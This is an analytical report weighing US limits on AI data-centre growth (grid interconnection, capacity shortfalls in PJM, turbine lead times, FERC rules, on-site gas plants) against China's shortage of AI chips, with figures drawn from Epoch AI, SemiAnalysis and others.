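# Limits on AI development inside the United States, weighed against the strategic importance of China's capabilities

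## What is being compared, and how it is measured

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies can buy the best chips and have plenty of customers and capital, but they have trouble getting electricity, permits, skilled workers and the consent of communities where they want to build. China has abundant electricity and builds quickly, but it lacks advanced chips, largely because of export controls, the American and allied rules that restrict sales of these chips and the machines that make them to Chinese buyers. This report examines whether the limits at home or China's capabilities do more to determine the American position in AI.

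The argument over electricity is recent. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner contrasted America's flat power supply with China's rapid growth in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is a billion watts) of electric capacity by 2028. A month later *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that the China analyst Rui Ma had returned from a tour of the country's AI hubs, where people regarded energy as a "solved problem". By November OpenAI was warning of an "electron gap", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, was predicting that China would win the AI race.

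*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, disputed this. It argued that electricity matters to AI only because it runs chips, and that China would be short of chips even with unlimited power. Much of the disagreement depends on what people count and which units they use.

### Compute and what goes into it

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. It depends on the number and quality of the chips that operators have installed and powered. During training, a model learns patterns from data through small calculations, about 10<sup>26</sup> of them for a recent frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date), according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Experiments, dead ends and models that companies never release use many times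 as much compute as the final training run. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, uses compute for as long as the model is in service.

A company with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers. Anthropic, drawing on public data and its own research, holds that models' capabilities grow predictably with the compute and energy used to train them. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it wanted more American power plants, but demand from paying users also puts pressure on compute. In a May 2026 analysis listed in *AI scaling*, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Researchers, data and better algorithms also matter, and a country can be stronger in those than in chips.

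Producing compute takes chips, power, permission to build, workers and money. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Permits and workers mostly affect when the building and its electricity supply are ready, so for the owner of the chips, a missing permit or a shortage of electricians has much the same effect as a shortage of power.

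### The smaller of two quantities

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of any other input changes nothing. For compute, a simple rule is enough to find it:

*Usable compute = the smaller of the chips at hand and the chips that the available power can run.*

Suppose a company owns chips that need 1 GW but has only 0.6 GW of power. It has 0.6 GW of usable compute and the rest of its chips sit idle, so power is the binding constraint. Buying chips that need another 0.2 GW would not increase its usable compute, but finding another 0.2 GW of power would raise it to 0.8 GW. If the company found 0.4 GW instead, it could run all its chips, and any further power would add no compute unless it also bought more chips.

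*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, treats chips sitting unused in warehouses as a real possibility. As data-centre operators sign longer contracts with chip designers, delivery dates may become fixed in advance, and chips could then arrive at sites that don't have the power to run them.

A country with 1 GW of spare power but chips for only 0.3 GW has 0.3 GW of usable compute. However cheaply or quickly it can build a new power station, the station adds no usable compute until more chips arrive. Epoch AI places China roughly in this position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects China's chip shortage to worsen because demand for compute is growing exponentially.

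China can thus have a large surplus of electricity that is, for now, of little use to its AI companies. The surplus would matter more if the chip shortage eased. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, argued early on that if competitive Chinese chips emerged, the ability to add power quickly could let Chinese companies run huge training clusters. People who agree that chips are the binding constraint today may therefore still disagree about what the constraint will be in five years.

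The rule needs care because power has to reach the chips, and a national surplus may be in the wrong place. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has the electricity but has trouble getting it to data centres. Adding up sites can hide the same problem. If one site has chips for 1 GW and power for 0.6 GW, and another has chips for 0.4 GW and power for 0.8 GW, their totals match at 1.4 GW. But the first can run only 0.6 GW of chips and the second only 0.4 GW, or 1 GW in all, unless someone moves the chips.

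The timing of power supply matters as well as the amount. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs an American data centre of 100 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. The result depends on assumptions about future revenue, and they call their conclusions tentative, but it does explain why companies will pay a high price to get power early. In a country with this much capital, a power shortage tends to cause delays, so it is useful to measure the shortage by how many months of compute are lost.

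Idle chips also don't prove that power is short, because installation time alone could explain them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were operating. By Epoch AI's count, newly sold capacity doubles every nine months. If the whole stock grows at that pace and each chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about a fifth of all chips sold will be waiting at any moment, even with ample power everywhere.

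### Announced, permitted, under construction, operating

Data-centre capacity passes through stages, and press reports often omit the stage. Announced capacity is what a company says it will build. Permitted capacity has official approval but may lack financing or a grid connection. Capacity under construction has crews working on site, and operating capacity can run computers today.

Correct figures for the same data-centre programme can differ thirtyfold, depending on whether they measure planned or operating capacity. Stargate, the $500 billion programme led by OpenAI, should exceed 9 GW by 2029, according to an April 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. In April 2026, 0.3 GW of it was operating, all in Abilene, Texas, and six more American sites were under construction.

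Even a ranking of single sites depends on whether it uses operating or planned capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW operating and 1,925 MW planned. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is first by planned capacity, at 2,263 MW in 2028. Plans can also be delayed. Epoch AI found from satellite images that work on Fairwater's second phase had paused in January 2025. Epoch AI counts a planned site only if construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely, so its totals will be well below totals based on announcements.

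Operating capacity is the most power a site can draw, and the site may draw less. The figure is usually an estimate. Epoch AI works from permits, company statements and satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and it estimates that about 80 percent of its figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 1,000 MW could easily be one of 750 or 1,300 MW. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of Elon Musk's SpaceX, at 946 MW, and New Carlisle's lead over it is well within that margin of error.

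### Total power and IT capacity

A gigawatt of data centre can mean either IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, or total site power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying IT capacity by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site. The AI chips account for only about 40 percent of total power, because the servers around them also need processors, memory and network equipment.

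Mixing the two measures can lead an analyst to misidentify the binding constraint. If a company's servers need 1 GW of IT capacity and its grid connection delivers 1 GW in total, the connection can support only 0.71 to 0.83 GW of computers, depending on the overhead, so the company is short of power by at least a sixth. The choice of measure also changes the cost per gigawatt. For the same buildings and servers, Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity is about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power.

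### Why a gigawatt is not a fixed amount of compute

Chips differ in how much calculation they do per watt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips, designed by the Chinese company Huawei. Its IT capacity of 170 MW is 18 percent of Colossus 2's, but its compute is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Each megawatt in Horinger therefore yields about two-fifths as much compute as a megawatt at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing the two countries in gigawatts would overstate China's compute relative to that of the United States. The smaller-of-two rule counts chips by the power they need, so its result has to be corrected for this difference in compute per watt.

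The same correction applies over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Those rates imply that compute per watt rises by about 40 percent a year, so a gigawatt of data center opening in 2026 provides roughly twice the computing capacity of one that opened in 2024.

Analysts avoid this problem by counting in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Horinger comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is also imperfect, because it relies on the manufacturer's rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei's ratings may not reflect performance in practice.

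### Shares of world compute

A country's share of AI compute depends on whether analysts count chips by location or by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up, and finds that 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Epoch's count by owner gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. Someone who saw these two figures for China in separate articles might mistake the difference for a doubling of its share within a year.

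The two counts can assign the same chips to different countries. An American company's data centre in Malaysia is American by owner and Malaysian by location, and if a Chinese company rents it, the chips' user is Chinese. The count by owner also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

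The Chinese figures in any such comparison are less reliable than the American ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026) describe the Chinese data in their charts as lower-bound estimates, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The charts draw on Epoch AI's data, so they do not independently confirm Epoch's counts. Epoch AI's database of individual data centres, most of them American, covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

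### The lag of models

Analysts usually compare the models themselves by counting the months between one country's best model reaching a given level of performance and the other country's reaching it. The result depends on which tests the analyst picks and on when companies choose to release their models.

This lag cannot be converted into a share of compute. A model released today reflects the chips that one developer had during training some months ago, not the nation's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, with the rest going to other developers and other purposes. The follower also has an easier task in one respect, because better software and hardware make it cheaper each year to match a level that others have already reached.

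A country with a seventh of its rival's compute could trail by only a few months in its best model and still be unable to serve as many users or run as many experiments. "Lead" can refer to models or to compute, and the gap in models may narrow while the gap in compute widens.

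## Electricity from the grid

Most American data centres run on power from the public grid. A new one needs a grid connection, and the grid needs enough power plants to cover the few hours of the year when supply is tightest. Parts of the United States are short of both, and connecting data centres faster would not by itself add power plants.

### From request to connection

Interconnection is the process of study, agreement and construction that a power plant or large electricity user must complete before joining the grid. The developer first submits a request. Engineers then carry out a system impact study, in which they add the project to a computer model of the grid, simulate peak demand and look for equipment that would overload. They estimate the cost of the necessary upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. In a second study, engineers work out how to connect the site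 physically and produce another cost estimate. If the developer accepts it, the developer and the utility sign an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building. Every major American grid follows roughly this sequence, according to Works in Progress.

A signed agreement with a utility does not guarantee the date power will arrive. In *US Grid Constraints* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a familiar pattern in which a utility promises a data centre 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, while the developer may have had to post a large deposit or sign a contract to pay for power even if it goes unused. A site that depends on a new transmission line can wait much longer. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025)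 puts the average completion time for new lines since 2005 at more than ten years.

### Why the queues fill up

Grid operators have traditionally handled connection requests in order of arrival and charged little for them. Developers don't know what a connection will cost at a given site until engineers have studied it, so they have good reason to apply early, before they have a customer, and in several places. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and applies at four sites. The queue grows by 2,000 MW and engineers have four sites to study, although the developer will build on at most one. The wait gets longer for everyone, which gives the next developer more reason to apply early.

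When projects withdraw from the connection queue, engineers have to repeat studies. Each study assumes that the projects earlier in the queue will be built and pay for their upgrades. If a project that was going to pay for a new line drops out, the line disappears from the plan, and the results for later projects may no longer hold. In an extreme case reported by Works in Progress, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already operating. The backlog has grown even though grid operators now ask for higher deposits and proof of land rights. They also study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal changes less and several projects share the cost of a large upgrade.

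Power plants and large users wait in separate queues, and the best-known statistics describe the plants. The median plant connected in 2023 had waited 55 months, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. For connection agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months. Developers withdrew 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. Almost 40 percent of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at the system impact study, when developers first saw the upgrade costs.

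Figures for large users are less complete. In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Much of the requested demand is probably speculative. PJM Interconnection, the largest American grid operator, serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its study of a connection request alone takes about two years for both power plants and large data centres, according to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*.

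The queue may no longer be the main obstacle for power plants in PJM. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that about 57 GW of proposed plants have finished their studies and have received or signed agreements. Since 2020, however, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. The main reasons were problems getting permits, equipment or financing, which faster studies would not have solved.

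### Why a gigawatt of solar counts for less than a gigawatt

For most of the year, America has the spare electricity that Works in Progress describes. In Texas, 42 percent of generating and transmission capacity went unused for half of 2024. But grid operators have to plan for the hours when supply is tightest, and a plant's nominal output is a poor guide to what it will deliver then.

They use accredited capacity instead, which is the part of a plant's nominal output that the grid operator counts on when supply is tightest. For a gas plant, the operator deducts an amount for the risk of breakdowns. For solar, wind and batteries, it estimates how much more demand the grid could reliably serve with the new equipment, which depends on what the grid already has.

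On a grid where demand reaches 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 90 GW at 8 p.m., after sunset, the first solar farms improve reliability because they produce power at 5 p.m. Once they supply 10 GW at that hour, other plants have to provide 90 GW at both times. More solar would reduce the need at 5 p.m. but not at 8 p.m., so it would add almost nothing to reliability.

Texas prices have changed as this example suggests. Between 2020 and 2025, as solar capacity grew several-fold, the price of power at 1 pm fell from 93 percent of the price in the most expensive hour to 39 percent. In some congested parts of the state, planners now assign additional solar a capacity value of about zero.

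Batteries lose value in a similar way. A 1 GW battery that lasts four hours can cover a 1 GW shortage for four hours. Once the grid has enough of these batteries, the remaining danger comes from longer shortages. Over an eight-hour shortage, the same battery can sustain only 0.5 GW. Eight-hour batteries would then be worth more, until the grid had enough of those too.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect solar and batteries each to add more than 20 GW of nominal capacity a year in the United States. But they expect total accredited capacity from all types of plant to grow by barely 15 GW a year, with annual growth rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Factories, homes and other users will need some of this new capacity.

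### The shortfall in PJM

Grid headroom is what remains for new users:

*Headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves.*

PJM buys capacity in advance through auctions. For the December 2025 auction, which covers the year starting in June 2027, *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) gives a forecast peak of 164,579 MW and a reserve target of 20 percent, which together call for about 197,500 MW of nominal capacity. Accredited capacity averages 77.2 percent of nominal capacity across PJM's power plants, so covering peak demand and reserves requires about 152,400 MW of accredited capacity. This requirement is lower than the peak itself because PJM's accreditation is so strict. Subtracting the raw peak from accredited capacity would mix two units and greatly exaggerate the shortage.

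The auction secured 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply contributed another 11,299 MW, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). That makes 145,777 MW in total:

*145,777 − 152,400 = −6,623 MW.*

PJM now gives the shortfall as 6,517 MW. The difference appears to be 106.5 MW of demand from customers who have agreed to use less when prices are high, which PJM subtracts from the requirement. PJM puts the reserve margin at 14.4 percent, though the rounded factors above would give about 14.7 percent. It had met its requirement in every earlier auction since the system began in 2007.

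Demand grew much faster than supply. Forecast peak demand was 5,250 MW higher than in the previous auction, but PJM procured only 371 MW more capacity. The power company NRG (2025) counted 774 MW from new plants and improvements to existing ones. A price cap kept out about 810 MW of more expensive offers, but PJM would have been about 5,700 MW short even with them. The cap may matter more over time if it discourages investment.

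The shortfall raises the risk of a shortage above PJM's target of no more than one in ten years, but it does not make blackouts certain. The next auction, for the year starting in June 2028, had a similar result. PJM (2026) reported in July that it had secured 149,182 MW, about 3,400 MW more than the year before, but was still 6,831 MW short.

These results also depend on a demand forecast. By PJM's figures, each megawatt taken off the forecast peak reduces the requirement by 0.926 MW, so a peak about 7 GW (4 percent) lower would have closed the 2027/28 gap. Data centres account for 30 of the 32 GW by which PJM expects its peak to grow between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). Much of the shortage will disappear if many of these data centres open late or turn out to be duplicate requests, but if they open on schedule,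 PJM will have little time to find the missing capacity.

Other regions are under strain too. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that national headroom is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. They also cite a 2025 assessment by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, that found 13 of 23 areas could run short of capacity within ten years. That finding covers a decade, so it cannot confirm the 2027 date. SemiAnalysis sells access to the models behind its forecast, which makes the forecast hard for outsiders to check.

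### Turbines and transformers

High prices would normally lead companies to build new gas plants, but gas turbines and the transformers that raise a plant's output to grid voltage now take three to four years to arrive, up from a historical norm of about 18 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that developing a gas plant used to take about two years and now takes at least four. Combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat of one turbine to drive a second, can take six.

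A utility that decides in December 2026 to build a gas plant would have to wait until the end of 2030 to open it, or as late as 2032 for a combined-cycle plant. With the shorter lead times of the past, it could have expected to open the plant at the end of 2028. Part of this wait can overlap with the interconnection queue if the developer orders a turbine before it has an interconnection agreement, but it then risks having nowhere to install the turbine. Few plants are far enough along to open sooner. SemiAnalysis expects, based on satellite images and construction records, that the country will add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, with larger additions from 2028.

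Data centres need transformers for their own connections, so they compete with power plants for some of the same factory capacity. In 2025 Anthropic put the wait for transformers and circuit breakers from American manufacturers at about three years. There are some signs that turbine supply is easing. SemiAnalysis reports that more turbines are becoming available for resale and warns that orders for large turbines may be near a temporary peak. Buyers who want to build plants beside their data centres may benefit before utilities do.

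### Forecasts of demand

Published forecasts differ partly because some cover only AI while others cover all data centres, and some leave out cooling. The table lists the main forecasts. Anthropic's 2025 paper is the source for the earlier SemiAnalysis forecast and for those of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The longer PJM forecast comes from Howland (2026), *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

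| Forecast | Published | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | March 2024 | IT capacity for AI in the United States, 2028 | 56 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | December 2024 | All American data centres, 2028 | 74–132 GW |
| RAND | 2025 | AI worldwide, 2028 | 117 GW |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | AI in the United States, 2028 | At least 50 GW |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | June 2026 | Additions to American data centres | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW by 2030 |
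| Howland, citing PJM | August 2026 | Possible growth in data-centre demand in PJM by 2038 | 70 GW |

The 56 GW of IT capacity in the first row would require roughly 67 to 78 GW of total site power, including cooling and other losses. The 84 GW in the newest SemiAnalysis forecast appears to be a yearly rate, because SemiAnalysis also expects annual demand for on-site power equipment alone to pass 50 GW by 2029. If so, data centres would add about four times as much demand in 2030 as the grid was adding in accredited capacity. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to supply most of the difference.

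Anthropic based its 50 GW estimate on forecasts like these and on the American share of the world's data-centre power use, which was almost half. It did not say whether the figure was IT capacity or total site power. The estimate looks reasonable so far. If data centres added 21 GW a year for three years, the total would be 63 GW, although some of it would serve ordinary computing.

Anthropic's forecast for individual sites looks less likely to come true. The company expected to use a 2 GW data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. In November 2026 the largest operating site on Epoch AI's list was about 1 GW, and the largest planned one was due to reach 2.3 GW in 2028. Several developers plan campuses of 5 GW or more in Texas, but SemiAnalysis considers only a few of them real.

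### Using less power at the tightest hours

A data centre that reduces its demand when the grid is short of power needs less new capacity to supply it. If data centres in PJM had committed to cutting the forecast peak by about 7 GW, and PJM had been able to rely on them, the 2027/28 auction would have met its target. They could do this by moving computing work to another time or place, running backup generators or discharging batteries.

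Occasional shutdowns could reduce a data centre's operating time much less than waiting for a grid connection would. If a data centre shut down completely for 100 hours a year over 15 years, it would lose about two months of operation. If that flexibility got it connected two years sooner, it would gain far more operating time than it lost.

However, the number of hours is an assumption, and a developer may not know it in advance. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues believe that flexible demand could make room for tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow its adoption. A shortage lasting days would also exhaust most batteries, and a data centre would then have to run on its generators or sit idle.

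The grid operator PJM wants to offer three services to customers who can limit how much power they take from the grid. The first is a temporary service for customers waiting for upgrades. The second provides a fixed amount of guaranteed power, which the customer may not exceed, and the third comes with no guarantee. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that customers would have to show they can cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second.

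The Southwest Power Pool, which runs a grid in the central states, already offers a conditional service that can last up to seven years. It is proposing another that would cut off a customer's supply whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour. A data centre's operator would have to estimate how often that might happen to know what the connection was worth.

Operators need these reductions to be orderly. When many data centres switch to backup power at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. After an incident on July 22, 2026, PJM proposed rules that would require large computing sites to stay connected through brief disturbances.

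### Auctions and the Texas rules

Flexible demand makes better use of existing capacity, but grid operators still have to decide which projects to connect first. Works in Progress proposes selling places in a fast lane for grid connections. Operators would study a small group of projects several times a year and admit the highest bidders. Developers know more than officials about their own projects, including whether the neighbours are likely to object, so those with weak projects would be unwilling to bid much.

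PJM and two other operators have proposed fast lanes for projects chosen by official criteria rather than by auction. The main evidence for auctions comes from fishing, where tradable quotas ended a dangerous race to catch the season's whole supply in a few days. The comparison is reasonable for speculative requests. But an auction would not deliver turbines any sooner, and the highest bidder might be a data centre that made the capacity shortage worse.

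Texas has long connected power plants faster than other regions by letting them join before all the grid upgrades are complete, on the condition that the operator can cut their output when lines are full. Plants elsewhere can usually choose a similar service, but 87 percent of requests, measured by capacity, are for a slower, guaranteed connection. Only plants with that guarantee can be paid for being available at peak times. A plant without it provides cheap energy for much of the year but little accredited capacity.

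Texas extended the idea to large users in rules that took effect in July 2026. ERCOT limits how much power each site may draw from the grid. A data centre with 1,000 MW of demand and a limit of 100 MW can run at full size if its own new plant supplies the other 900 MW. A site without a plant can connect at full size if, until the utility finishes the upgrades, it lets ERCOT reduce its demand when lines are congested. The first arrangement lets a site use more power sooner within the limits of the existing lines, though ERCOT does not present it as a faster connection. It is too early to know how many projects will use the rules.

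### Federal rules for large users

Outside most of Texas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while the states control where data centres may build and what local customers pay. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to consider a national rule for users above 20 MW, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). In December FERC ordered PJM to create the three flexible services for data centres beside power plants.

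On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose better ones, rather than issuing a single national rule. It wanted clearer studies, flexible services, and protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades needed to serve large users. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators fail to fix these problems (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

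By early December all six had filed proposals, which FERC was still considering. The proposals would set different terms for developers in each region. New England's would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies, while the Southwest Power Pool's would limit how much other customers pay for upgrades.

PJM (2026) has made the most ambitious proposal, which is to study power plants and large users together and cut the process from two years to one. It has asked FERC to decide within 120 days and expects to accept the first requests under the new process in late November 2027. The first studies would finish in late 2028 at the earliest, and construction would follow.

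Some of the plan's intended beneficiaries object to it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told PJM that combining the studies could lengthen delays. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, also predicts slower connections. Both groups represent companies that might have to pay more under the plan, but a combined study does carry a risk, because a data centre's withdrawal could change the results for the power plants in the same group. PJM hopes to reduce that risk by asking for money and proof of readiness earlier.

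On October 9, FERC rejected most of an earlier, tougher PJM plan, which would have let the grid operator cut off large users that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on states' powers and might be discriminatory.

A dispute over who should pay has also delayed PJM's emergency purchase of capacity. PJM had planned to take offers from September 30, but FERC approved only part of the scheme (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). PJM (2026) filed a revised version on October 29 and now hopes to begin on March 1, 2027. The purchase is meant to cover the shortfall of about 6,800 MW in the year starting June 2028. A developer that won a contract in 2027 and only then ordered a gas turbine would probably not open its plant until 2031.

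## Power plants built on site

A developer that cannot wait for a grid connection can build a power plant beside its data centre. On-site generation is also called behind-the-meter power because the plant is on the customer's side of the utility's meter. Elon Musk's xAI made the method famous in 2024, when it used mobile gas generators to open its first Memphis data centre in about four months. Two years later, *Bypassing the Grid* reported on-site projects at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Thomas, who wrote it, runs Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects through permits and satellite images.

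Most on-site plants are meant to be a data centre's main power source only until the utility connects it. The generators then become its backup, which saves roughly $1 million per megawatt on diesel generators. Other sites may stay off the grid for much longer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect. But Thomas points out that another Meta site in the state, at Bowling Green, is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and that Meta has offered to pay for transmission lines. Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate* reports that most companies that promote off-grid data centres admit they want a connection eventually.

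A site can also have both a plant and a small grid connection. If a 1,000 MW data centre has a 1,200 MW plant and may take up to 250 MW from the grid, it can normally run on its own power. If the whole plant fails, the data centre has to shed 750 MW of load or find that much backup power.

### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Gas turbines compress air, burn gas in it and use the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on the ground, while industrial turbines are simpler machines that start more slowly. Piston engines work like car engines on a larger scale. In fuel cells, oxygen ions pass through a ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, which produces electricity, water and carbon dioxide without combustion.

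Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) compared the machines in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, written for SemiAnalysis. The costs below include installation.

| Machine | Output of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Time from cold start to full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 5–10 minutes |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | About 20 minutes |
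| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | About 10 minutes |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | Probably too slow for backup |

Large combined-cycle plants use less fuel than any of the turbines or engines in the table, but they take about two years to build once the turbines have arrived. Small machines also make it cheaper to keep spares. An off-grid plant has to keep running when one unit breaks down while another is under repair. For a site that needs 200 MW, Pandey and colleagues suggest 26 engines of 11 MW or nine turbines of 30 MW, totaling 286 or 270 MW. One 400 MW turbine could supply the site, but its spare would have to be another 400 MW turbine.

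OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will have 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Most of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and 10 to 17 percent is spare capacity. At that ratio, a gigawatt of generators supports about 0.6 GW of computers.

### Orders and operating plants

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site AI power by September 2026. Buyers placed about 20 GW of these in the second quarter. If the count refers to the generators' nominal output, the orders could support around 46 GW of IT capacity at the Shackelford ratio. Yet SemiAnalysis expected on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of IT capacity by the end of 2026.

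Outsiders cannot check the 75 GW, but other firms have counted operating plants themselves. In mid-2026 Thomas identified 59 American projects with about 90 GW of planned generation, of which 2 GW was operating, at four sites. Another 1.2 percent of the total was under construction, 36 percent had permits and 60 percent was at an earlier stage. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 2 GW of on-site gas power operating worldwide and 114 GW planned.

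Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW of generators to be operating by the end of 2026, while SemiAnalysis's similar figure was for IT capacity. At Shackelford's ratio of generators to computers, 3 GW of generators would run about 1.8 GW of computers, so the two forecasts don't match. The two firms may also disagree about Shackelford. In September, SemiAnalysis expected it to start up imminently, while Thomas thought most of its power would arrive in 2027.

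### Epoch AI's case against a power crisis

Companies will pay for their own plants because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, a point on which Epoch AI based its December 2025 argument. In the most advanced data centres, chips cost about ten times as much as power, so tripling the price of power raises the combined cost by about 18 percent, from $11 to $13 for every $10 spent on chips. A company that can afford the chips is unlikely to leave them idle to avoid that increase.

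Epoch AI also argued, against the usual reading, that America's flat electricity supply was weak evidence of how fast the country could build. Supply had hardly grown for decades, but neither had demand, and prices had barely risen after inflation, which suggested that Americans had not wanted much more power.

Epoch AI projected that American AI data centres would need 30 to 80 GW by 2030, then tested its case against 100 GW, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. It looked at three main sources:

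- Two turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, planned to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030.
- Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, which Epoch AI counted as 40 GW of dependable supply for data centres.
- By one estimate, the existing grid could serve another 76 GW of data centres if they cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, at the tightest hours.

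It concluded that power shortages would probably delay data centres by months rather than years.

The argument about cost is stronger than the supply total, because most of those turbines will go abroad. American customers provide roughly 20 to 40 percent of the large manufacturers' revenue, and if they buy the same share of turbines, 200 GW becomes 40 to 80 GW. Epoch AI's 80 percent allowance for reliability reduces that to 32 to 64 GW, and utilities want much of it. SemiAnalysis forecasts 15 to 20 GW of new accredited capacity a year, or 75 to 100 GW over five years, across all plants and users. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on flexible demand and off-grid plants, and Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has tried flexible demand at close to this scale.

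Demand may also exceed 100 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast appears to imply more than 200 GW of new data centres in five years. Epoch AI knew of estimates near 250 GW and doubted them. At that level, keeping delays to a few months would be much harder, however much companies were willing to pay, because outbidding another buyer for a turbine does not increase the total supply, which grows only when factories expand.

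### How soon a plant pays for itself

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, and that selling access to AI models brings in up to $100 billion per gigawatt a year. At that upper figure, 18 days of revenue would pay for the plant, or 20 days of gross profit at the 90 percent margin they assume.

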